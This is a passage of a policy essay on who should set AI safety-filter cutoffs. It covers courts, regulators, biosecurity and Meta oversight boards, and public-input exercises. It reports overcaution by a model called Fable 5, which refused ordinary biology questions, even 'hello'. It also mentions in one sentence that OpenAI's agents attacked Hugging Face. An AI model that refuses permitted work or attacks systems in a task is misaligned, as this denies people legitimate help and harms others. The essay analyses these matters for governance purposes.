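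On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two to one. The statute behind it, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. The majority held that the government did not need to show malice, and found that the dispute over the contract term, rather than Anthropic's public statements, had prompted the designation. According to Steptoe, the dissenting judge thought the statute did require malice.

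Under the two rulings, the department can order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from work they do for it, but the California court's injunction still blocks the broader designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

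Mondaq reports that the majority in the appeals ruling saw a risk in how Anthropic trains Claude, because the training could constrain the department's operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. Any developer that trains a model to refuse some requests has the same kind of influence over it, including developers that never sell to the military. While the ruling stands, the department can treat that influence as a security risk without showing bad intent, which gives developers who want defense work a reason to train for fewer refusals.

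### How a regulator could define acceptable risk

The US government did not publish how much risk it would accept in either dispute. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI describe how a regulator could decide how much to accept. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a regulator might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

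Before choosing the level of a limit, the regulator has to specify which harms it covers, when and where they count, and how directly the AI system must have caused them. A limit on harm within 12 months fits a company's yearly cycle but would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. The right level also depends on how many harms the limit covers. US rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later merged them into one limit of 100 in a million, which looks looser but allows about the same total risk.

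The regulator also has to decide whether to limit total risk or only the risk that AI adds. Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the added risk where the danger already exists, as with cyberattacks. They want it measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 compares log-odds, which would change by almost the same amount in both cases, so a regulator who wanted to limit the number of deaths couldn't adopt its cutoff unchanged.

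Regulators in other industries have set acceptable levels of risk in a few ways. Some looked at the risks people already take in everyday life, such as driving. A few weighed costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied another industry or country, which may be why many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. Their limits for large accidents vary much more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. An AI regulator that copied one of these limits would still have to explain its choice.

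UK nuclear regulation uses two risk limits. A risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI filter could similarly withhold answers above an upper risk limit, release those below a lower one, and send the rest to a fallback or to verified users in an access tier. This would give the developer a better option than refusing doubtful requests, but critics have called the nuclear rule vague, and "grossly disproportionate" would be no easier to apply to software.

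A limit on the risk from a whole service is also hard to turn into a cutoff for each answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator allows a service to add a one-in-10,000 chance per year of some catastrophe, and that the service gives 100 million answers a year on related subjects. If every answer carried the same risk, each could add no more than a one-in-a-trillion chance. At that volume, a tester would need about 30,000 years of harmless answers to confirm with 95% confidence that the risk was that low.

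Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to guide the rules rather than settle each decision. US nuclear regulators already use safety goals in this way, to judge whether power plants need new general requirements. For AI, the regulator or company would first set the acceptable risk of a given harm, then map the ways a model could lead to it. It would use that map to work out which abilities would push the risk past the limit. Developers would test for those abilities, which they can measure more reliably than risk, and add safeguards to any model that had them.

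The main objection is that the estimates are poor. There are few past incidents to learn from, and experts have to guess at much of the rest. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Regulators could make their own estimates, or ask separate assessors to judge each stage of an attack so that no one person controls the total, but both take expertise that a new regulator may lack. Koessler and colleagues still think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the limit. Companies already make the same judgment whenever they release a model, usually without stating how much risk they accept. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder to declare a risk acceptable afterward.

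### The case for a common floor

A government could set a minimum level of protection and let developers exceed it. A common minimum would help because someone refused by one model can ask another, so one company's strict filter achieves little when a rival with an equally capable model has a loose one. It would also make companies count harm to strangers, which the B/H rule requires but a company choosing alone may leave out. Anthropic has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

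Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, but intelligence agencies know more about who wants to carry out an attack and how capable those people are. Estimating H and much of p in the rule depends on that knowledge, so a developer that sets its cutoff alone has to guess.

Such rules can take a long time to write. China took 21 months to get from its technical document of February 2024 to a national standard in force. Over a similar period, several competitors can match what was a frontier model, which changes what is worth withholding. The June order took effect within hours, but Anthropic received no detailed reasons for it, and it had not gone through the process Anthropic wanted. A law could avoid some of these problems by defining the harms and the procedure and letting an agency update the tests. The Chinese standard already separates its rules from its tests,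 since the question banks can change every month without a new standard.

The measures governments have used so far are also crude. The Chinese quota counts an insulting answer the same as one that helps a terrorist, and a test that records only refusals and answers has no category for a fallback. The June order closed a narrow gap by removing two whole models. A better floor would set a separate limit for each harm, strict for weapons that could kill thousands and looser for insults, and would also cap false refusals. Regulators could check these limits with secret test questions, without dictating a score for anyone's classifier. Test results would still be an imperfect measure of real harm, but this approach would treat developers alike even when their classifiers use different scales.

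Political pressure is harder to design around. Within four months, the same administration punished Anthropic for keeping limits on its models and then took two models away because their limits seemed too weak. In February the government wanted fewer restrictions on its own use, and in June it wanted to keep a capability away from foreigners. These aims are compatible, and a government with both could set minimum restrictions that bind everyone except itself.

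Such a floor would not cover surveillance or autonomous weapons, the uses that Anthropic and the Defense Department fell out over. To cover them, a legislature would have to pass a law that binds the government as a customer, and courts would have to enforce it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests that the law would need clear wording. According to Steptoe, the majority held that courts should read ambiguous parts of the procurement statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

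## Independent boards as keepers of the cutoff

A custodian board is independent of both the developer's management and government, and has the power to set or change the cutoff. In principle it gains nothing from a looser cutoff and doesn't face elections, but its independence depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss its members. Its usefulness depends on what information it sees, how fast it can act and whether its decisions bind the developer.

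There is no public record of a developer or government giving an independent board control of the numeric cutoff on a deployed AI system. The best evidence comes from boards that made similar decisions about dangerous research and social media posts, and from AI bodies that hold some of the same powers.

### The biosecurity board and two flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that someone could misuse. In autumn 2011 it reviewed two unpublished papers on the transmission of H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to the journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*.

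The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which had funded both studies, reported in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) that the Department of Health and Human Services agreed and passed the advice to the authors and journals, who were free to ignore it.

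Paul Keim, the board's chair, said all its members agreed that the details had to be removed. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) quotes him as expecting the information to get out eventually. He hoped a delay would give vaccine and drug developers a head start. CIDRAP is a research centre at the University of Minnesota, and its director, Michael Osterholm, sat on the board.

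Both journals held the papers back, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) recounts. The editor of *Science* had agreed to cooperate only if there was a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. The government said it was building such a system, which would have worked much like an access tier. By March 2012 officials had decided it was too difficult and in effect dropped it, which left the board to choose between full publication and none.

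The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The Secretary of Health and Human Services accepted the advice in April.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the standard the members applied. They favoured open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create "a significant and near-term risk" to public health and safety, or unless the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. Eighteen members accepted this written cutoff but disagreed about which side of it one paper fell on. The majority thought the revised paper would not enable misuse soon and might help health officials track the virus. They also feared that withholding it would damage international cooperation against pandemics.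 The minority thought the paper would enable misuse immediately, while any help with tracking the virus would take longer.

A numeric cutoff would have required each board member to estimate the probability of misuse. That would have shown how much their estimates differed, but they would still have disagreed about what the paper made possible.

It is hard to tell how much of the reversal came from new evidence. The researchers had revised their papers and supplied more data, and the board had received a classified security briefing. But Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* describes a leaked letter to NIH in which Osterholm, who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He wrote that most of the experts who spoke did this kind of research and so had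 an interest in the result. NIH had not invited the disinterested scientists he suggested, and nobody who tracked influenza on the front line attended. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever been to. NIH officials had not responded when the article appeared.

The board's charter makes complaints like this likely. Under the version reproduced in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints up to 25 voting members. An NIH employee calls or approves every meeting and prepares every agenda, so an agency that funds the research also controls when the board discusses it.

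After November 2012, NIH did not convene the board for almost two years. In July 2014 it told 11 of the 23 members by email that it was replacing them, according to CIDRAP's *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board*. NIH described this as routine rotation, and the members' terms had run well past their original four years. The chair at the time blamed the long gap on slow federal policy work, CIDRAP reported. Some biosafety experts outside government thought NIH had sidelined the board to keep it from interfering in research that NIH funds, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted in The Peninsula. Keim, one of the departing members, rejected the idea that NIH had targeted anyone for their views. Whatever its motive, NIH could stop the board from working just by not calling a meeting.

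NIH says the board's tasks now include advising on ways to limit misuse of AI models that could help design pathogens, such as safeguards on deployed models. The board could therefore recommend a stricter cutoff to a federal agency, but it has no power over developers.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created its Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post. The Board is far better protected than the biosecurity board. Under its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), existing members vote on new ones, who serve three-year terms for up to nine years in total. Members can be removed only for breaching the code of conduct, so Meta can't dismiss one because it dislikes a decision. Removal also requires a two-thirds vote of the other members and the approval of the managers and trustees of the Board's legal entities.

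The Board's power over Meta is narrower, since its rulings on individual posts bind the company but its policy recommendations do not, according to Meta's *Further asked questions*. Meta promises only to respond publicly to each recommendation, within 30 days according to Meta and 60 according to the Board. By August 2025, Meta had declined 46 recommendations, 12 of them after studying whether they were feasible, and had omitted or reframed another 26, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

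Changes Meta made in January 2025 tested this arrangement. The company loosened its rules on hateful conduct and reduced its use of automated detection. It also said its filters would need much higher confidence to take a post down, which amounts to raising a cutoff. Meta did this without the Board's agreement, and the bylaws gave the Board no way to suspend the changes.

The Oversight Board responded in April 2025 with its first rulings since the announcement. *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and outside its usual procedure, with no public sign that the company had first studied their effect on human rights. The Board made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess whether less automated detection would do more damage in some countries than others, especially those in a crisis such as a war.

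Meta agreed to little of this at first. Its *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) lists a recommendation to study the new rules' effects on vulnerable groups as "assessing feasibility". Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reports that the company gave the same answer about removing that word from its rules and did not commit to the Board's three other recommendations in that case.

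A board with binding power only over individual cases could have ordered Anthropic to let Fable 5 answer one biologist's question, but it could not have changed the classifier boundary that was blocking nearly all the others. Case-by-case rulings suit a platform where one post can matter to millions of readers. A cutoff applies to every request, so a board that oversees one needs binding power over the policy itself.

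The Board's funding has also turned out to be less secure than its members' seats. Meta funds it through a trust and appoints the trustees. The Oversight Board said Meta put in $130 million in 2019 and later another $150 million, which it can't take back. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Board co-chair Carozza announced money to last through 2028 but gave no amount. But according to unnamed sources in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. They said Meta was also sending the Board fewer cases. If the sources are right, Meta can shrink the Board without removing any members or breaking its promise about money already paid.

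### The nearest bodies in AI

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, chosen for their experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an arrangement meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, a power that grew in stages. Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board. The trustees also get advance notice of certain major board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

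The trustees can't use any of these powers to change a classifier directly. If they thought Fable 5's biology cutoff was too loose, they could appoint directors who agreed with them and wait for those directors to press management. That could work for a lasting disagreement about how cautious the company should be. But it would be a slow way to correct a cutoff that is wrong now, and replacing a director over a single cutoff would be disproportionate.

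OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures, up to stopping a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Those measures could presumably include a stricter cutoff. But the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, so it is part of the developer's own governance. And although it can demand more protection, the terms give it no matching duty to reduce false refusals.

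California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a role for outside assessors called independent verification organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations apply, what qualifies them and when it will suspend them. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

The verifiers will have no power to change a cutoff, so a developer could keep one that a verifier had reported as too loose. The law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. But if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that the developer had an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. That gives developers some reason to seek an audit, and perhaps to fix any problems it finds.

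SB 813 is more useful as a source of rules on independence. A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The verifier must not rely on that company for its operations or management, and each year it has to report changes in its funding and methods to the state. These rules would suit a custodian board too, but they don't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier next time, so a verifier can lose future business over a finding even when its current fee doesn't depend on the result.

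### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Experts can estimate how much a looser cutoff would raise the risk of an attack, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how much of that risk other people should accept in return for better answers about biology.

"Guaranteed safe AI", an approach that David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others set out in 2024, uses a verifier to check an AI system against a model of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. Dalrymple developed a related plan in Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Under both, stakeholders would deliberate on the acceptable level of risk, and engineers would then have to show that a system stays within it.

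For a filter, a panel of citizens and specialists might agree on a limit for each kind of harm, and a custodian board would turn those limits into cutoffs. The board could then defend a strict biology cutoff by showing how it follows from the panel's limit, and critics would know whether to dispute the panel's values or the board's calculations.

Deliberation would not settle every dispute. When the biosecurity board considered the flu papers, it already had an agreed standard, but its members still split, largely over facts. People also find it hard to reason about very small probabilities. Regulators in other industries set widely different limits for large accidents, and two careful panels could easily do the same. A panel would probably do better if it compared concrete choices, such as how many researchers to turn away for a given reduction in risk.

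### How a board could handle a request to loosen a cutoff

Suppose a developer wants to relax its biology filter because researchers keep complaining. A custodian board with binding power over the filter must approve the change. The board first asks for the filter's error rates at the current and proposed cutoffs. The figures below are invented.

| Test | Current cutoff | Proposed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
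| Harmless requests blocked, out of 100,000 ordinary biology requests | 2,000 | 800 |
| Harmful requests answered, out of 1,000 written by outside experts | 20 | 50 |

The change would spare 1,200 harmless requests in every 100,000 from refusal, but it would also raise the miss rate from 2% to 5%. To compare these effects, the board needs to know how common harmful requests are in real use. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, loosening the cutoff would let through 0.03 more harmful requests per 100,000, or one for every 40,000 harmless requests spared. If each false refusal does a user one unit of harm, the board should agree to the change as long as an additional miss does less than 40,000 units of harm on average.

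Most misses cause no harm, because the person fails or never tries. Suppose that a successful attack would do a billion units of harm. If one miss in 100,000 leads to such an attack, the average harm is 10,000 units per miss and the board should approve the change. If the rate is one in 10,000, the average is 100,000 units and the board should reject it. The developer's tests can't show which rate is right. The board has to choose one, perhaps with advice from intelligence agencies, and explain its choice.

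A good fallback would change the answer by making each false refusal less harmful. If it reduced that harm to 0.1 units, the limit on harm per additional miss would fall from 40,000 units to 4,000, and the board should refuse at either attack rate. The board might then ask the developer to loosen the cutoff only for verified researchers.

The board also needs a deadline, say 30 days, and a rule for what happens if it misses one. If a missed deadline counted as approval, a developer could submit so many requests that some got through without review. If it counted as refusal, the board could avoid a difficult vote by doing nothing. Refusal is the safer default where a mistake could kill many people, provided that the board has to publish an explanation for every missed deadline.

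In an emergency, two or three members on call could order a stricter cutoff within hours. The order would lapse after two weeks unless the full board renewed it. The developer could also tighten the filter on its own at any time, but would have to tell the board. A board with this power could have responded to the Amazon report on Fable 5 by ordering a narrow change to the cyber filter, without taking two models offline.

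After each decision, the board would publish its vote, its reasons, any dissent, both error rates and the attack rate it assumed, but it could withhold the classifier score at which the filter acts. The board should approve the error rates on its tests, not only a score. If it approved only a score, the developer could loosen the filter without changing the official cutoff by retraining the classifier to give the same requests lower scores.

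### Where this procedure could fail

A custodian board can't judge evidence the developer withholds. Under the bylaws of Meta's Oversight Board, Meta must send the Board the post, its history and the policy reason for the decision in each case, but it only "may" send data on how many people saw the post. Meta can therefore comply and still keep back much of what matters. A custodian board would face the same problem if the developer chose the sample of ordinary requests or, as Anthropic does now, decided which blocks counted as errors. The board would need its own secret test questions, its own staff to run them and access to a random sample of real traffic, with users' identities removed. Evaluators embedded at the company could help collect that sample.

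This testing would cost far more than most advisory boards spend. The biosecurity board's charter puts its yearly operating cost at $147,127, plus a fifth of one employee's time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate a single incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, OpenAI gave METR the credits free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This doesn't mean METR's findings were biased, but an evaluator without its own computing budget may have to ask the company it is examining for help. A levy on all large developers could pay for a board's testing without leaving it dependent on any one of them.

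Even a well-funded board might be too cautious. If an answer contributes to an attack, people will ask why the board allowed it, but few will trace a year's delay in a vaccine project to a board whose filter kept blocking the staff. Board members therefore have a personal reason to keep cutoffs strict, whatever the balance of harm and benefit. A majority of the biosecurity board voted to publish despite this incentive, but international health officials had argued for publication before that vote, and blocked users of a chatbot rarely have such powerful advocates. A limit on false refusals, like the one in China's standard, would require a board to consider them. Researchers should also be able to appeal against cutoffs they consider too strict, so that developers aren't the only ones asking for looser ones.

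Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for journals or social media. Meta's Oversight Board can take 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after about three months, so a board on that schedule could still be deciding a case about a model after its replacement. The Oversight Board's expedited reviews take at most 30 days, but Anthropic closed Fable 5, retrained its cyber classifier and reopened the model in less than 30. A board in charge of cutoffs could keep up only if it had tests ready before a launch and deliberated at length only over changes in principle.

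Whoever appoints an independent board's members, pays them or sets their agenda may gain influence over the cutoff. Specialists may also have a conflict of interest. The people who understand virology best, for example, often work in it and may benefit from looser rules. Excluding them would leave the board unable to judge the evidence, but it could take their testimony in public and allow only members with no stake in the outcome to vote.

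Putting the board under a government would protect it from the developer but expose it to political control. In April 2026 the Trump administration fired all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees a major US research funder, without giving a reason. Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* notes that members served staggered six-year terms, which were supposed to prevent a complete turnover. In 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee and chose their successors. The new committee cut the number of vaccines recommended for children. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law on advisory committees, Health Policy Watch reported, but by then the recommendations had changed. A custodian board would need a way to keep the old cutoff in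 force while a court decided whether its members' dismissal was legal.

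## The right to set a risk for others, and who answers for mistakes

A developer, a government, or even a custodian board that nobody can dismiss improperly has to explain what entitles it to decide how much danger other people live with. Someone who has never used an AI system can die in an attack planned with the help of one. That person had no part in choosing the cutoff and probably never knew it existed.

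### The argument from imposed risk

The case against leaving the decision to the developer rests on three premises:

1. Setting a cutoff imposes risk on people who are not the developer's customers.
2. Nobody may impose a serious risk on others without their consent or a fair procedure.
3. A private company has neither.

If all three hold, a developer should not set the cutoff alone. It could still build the harm estimator and propose a number. The argument leaves open who else should take part.

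The argument covers only some of the harms on a developer's list. Outsiders clearly bear the risk of a biological attack or a blackout, but they bear very little when a chatbot gives bad tax advice. A developer could reply that its cutoff lowers the risk, because the same model would be more dangerous without a filter. But the developer also chose to release the model, and the answers it lets through add some risk compared with not releasing it.

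Withholding answers can also hurt people who have never used the model, for example if a strict filter delays a vaccine or leaves a hospital's software unpatched. The argument therefore applies to cutoffs that are too strict as well as to those that are too loose.

### Risks that companies already impose

A literal requirement of consent would ban driving, since motorists endanger pedestrians without asking them. People accept this risk largely because of the procedure behind it. Legislatures set speed limits, drivers need a licence and insurance, and pedestrians can vote for the people who make the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel to describe a fair procedure as one that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. People may then accept the result even if they disagree with it.

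Developers can point out that companies routinely decide how much risk their products carry. A carmaker, for example, chooses how strong to make a door without a public vote, but the door must meet a legal minimum. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation.

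Laws like California's give AI developers wide freedom to choose their own risk thresholds. Developers have less freedom in the European Union, where regulators can challenge their choice.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wants governments to be able to overrule developers and block a model if outside assessment shows that its risks are unacceptable. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, quotes him on both points and criticises the comparison with drugs as superficial.

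### The right not to assist

A company that refuses a request is also exercising its own freedom. A locksmith doesn't need the neighbourhood's permission to refuse to teach a stranger to pick locks. Anthropic relied on a similar freedom when it refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for every lawful purpose.

A developer's freedom to decline to help can justify a strict cutoff but not a loose one, just as a locksmith's right to turn a student away doesn't give her a right to teach burglars. The developer can therefore cite this freedom in reply to people who want the model to withhold less, but not in reply to people who fear what it will tell others.

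A developer's freedom to refuse carries less weight when nobody else can provide the same help. A refusal may delay the user by only a few minutes if ten companies offer equally capable models. But if only one model can do the work, its developer's refusal has much the same effect as a legal ban, and users have a stronger claim to an explanation and an appeal.

### The people wrongly refused

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, tried Fable 5 when it launched in June 2026, and it refused every query, even the word "hello". In a Wall Street Journal story republished by Mint, he called it a nightmare that "one company can decide what questions we are allowed to ask". He suspected that his chat history, which included biology, had set off the filter.

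According to El HuffPost's *Anthropic lanza una versión para todos los públicos de su IA*, Unutmaz could use the model only in incognito mode, and other scientists suspected that Anthropic had labelled their profiles. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers also process the model's memory of earlier conversations, so they may have checked a biologist's "hello" together with months of conversations about biology.

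Anthropic told the Journal that it had needed to be "overly conservative" at first and was working to reduce unnecessary blocks. But when Fable 5 came back in July, after the export-control order, Unutmaz posted a screenshot in which the model appeared to refuse to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) quotes him saying he wouldn't waste any more time on it.

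Unutmaz complained about both errors and authority. A better classifier would fix the errors but give him no say over what counts as a security issue. Letting a government or a board set the cutoff would give him a say only if he could vote for its members, give evidence to it or appeal its decisions.

False refusals can also harm many people besides the scientist who is refused. The biologist writing for Cremieux asks readers to imagine every new model with Fable 5's launch safeguards, so that people could not ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. The biologist warns that heavy restrictions could hold back models that might greatly speed up the discovery of new treatments. This is an anonymous author's prediction, and researchers could still turn to other models in June 2026. But delays in treatment harm patients, who have no more say in the cutoff than the possible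 victims of an attack.

Users who are refused an answer can complain more easily than other people affected by the cutoff. They see a notice and can post it online within a minute. Protests by AI researchers led Anthropic to replace its hidden limits on help with model development. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, told the Journal that the guardrail had met with "uniform disdain". People endangered by a miss get no notice, and neither do patients whose treatment arrives late. A developer that responds to complaints will hear mainly from users, so it needs another way to learn what everyone else would accept.

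### What experts and the public say about risk limits

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts about 27 ways of reducing risk. One was to have a third party, such as a regulator or standards organisation, set red lines for a model's risk or capabilities. A company whose model crossed a red line would have to halt its development and deployment immediately.

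Between 51% and 78% of respondents, depending on the risk, agreed that the measure "would effectively reduce" four systemic risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and other threats to public health, and harmful discrimination. The question did not cover who should set the thresholds. Uuk and colleagues warn that agreement doesn't necessarily mean support for adopting a measure.

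Respondents also had to assume that the law required the measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Many who commented on the thresholds cited competition as a reason to doubt that companies would halt development.

The sample limits what the survey can show. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts and got 76 complete responses. About 41% of respondents worked in universities and 40% at nonprofits, but only six people worked in industry. The results also do not clearly favour outside controls over a company's own. Between 59% and 79% agreed that structures such as board risk committees and internal audit teams would reduce the risks, a slightly higher range than for third-party thresholds.

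An earlier workshop for the same project is more relevant to who should decide. Fifteen people rated a longer list of measures beforehand, and the workshop concluded, among other things, that many measures stop working if only self-interested providers control them. This supports outside involvement, but the group was very small.

The public seems to want AI to be much less risky than experts think it is. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians by Noetel's team. 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and 23% trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Four in five would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

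These answers support the claim that developers lack the public's consent, at least in Australia. They can't be used to set a cutoff, because the questions were about the danger from AI as a whole, while a cutoff applies to one answer at a time. Noetel describes no question about how many harmless requests people would let a filter block for the sake of safety. And if half the public rejects a 1% risk that the other half might accept, any limit will leave many people with a level of risk they would not have chosen.

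### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company could try to build the fair procedure it lacks. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's short account of an experiment that Huang and colleagues describe in full, acknowledged that a few developers set most of the values in AI models and that the public had little opportunity to weigh in. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

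Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. Software then sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the estimated share of the other. They started with the highest-scoring statement and worked down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The lowest score among the statements they kept was about 0.72.

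*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. It is a demanding kind, because the method multiplies the two groups' rates of support. A statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 75% of the smaller one scores only 0.675 and fails, even though about 85% of all participants agree with it. But the method protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group, so people scattered across both groups can still lose every vote.

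The researchers trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias across nine social categories and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its rules, so they could show only that the public's model had changed in the direction the public wanted.

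OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each ranked four possible answers to at least five prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

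OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed edits. After an internal review, the company adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. The immediate result was a revised document rather than a new model. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants, and said that public input was less likely to change the rules highest in its hierarchy.

Neither exercise asked people to set a cutoff, and OpenAI's method would need major changes to do so. Its participants judged answers in isolation and didn't weigh one principle against another, whereas setting a cutoff requires trading misses against false refusals. In both exercises, the company also kept the final decision. Public input of this kind can improve a developer's choice, but consulting people doesn't amount to getting their consent, and a company that is free to ignore the results keeps its advantage over the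 people it consulted.

In Seoul in 2024, developers pledged to include input from trusted outside parties when setting risk thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting such thresholds through deliberation among many affected groups. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 0% for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk is tolerable.

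### A worldwide user base without an electorate

Governments also struggle to meet the demand for consent. A US administration is accountable to American voters, but a pandemic that began with a chatbot's answer would kill people in other countries who had no vote. The June export-control order cut off every foreign user of Fable 5, and none of them could vote against the officials responsible.

Public-input exercises have the same gap on a smaller scale. Anthropic's participants all lived in the United States. About a third of OpenAI's did too, and OpenAI accepted only people who could read English. A custodian board could recruit members from many countries, but nobody in those countries would have elected them.

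If only worldwide consent could justify a cutoff, nobody would be entitled to set one. But a system with no cutoff answers everything and imposes the largest risk. The argument from imposed risk is more useful for comparing who might set the cutoff, since some decision-makers give affected people more say than others. It also favours international limits for harms that cross borders. At Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to define thresholds for severe risks, but their statement does not bind developers.

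### An appeal for people refused

To appeal a decision to withhold an answer, users need to know the reason for it. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn said at launch that the filter would redirect some legitimate questions, as La Opinión's *Claude Fable 5 no responderá preguntas de biología básica* (2026) reports. The notice that NDTV Profit quotes tells users that the safeguards are "intentionally broad" and may flag safe work. The notice is honest about the likelihood of mistakes, but it doesn't tell a biologist why a particular question was flagged, so the biologist has little to contest.

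People rejected for Anthropic's cyber access tiers can reapply, but Anthropic also judges the new application. An independent reviewer would be fairer. But a hearing over a single refused chat message would take longer than finding the answer elsewhere.

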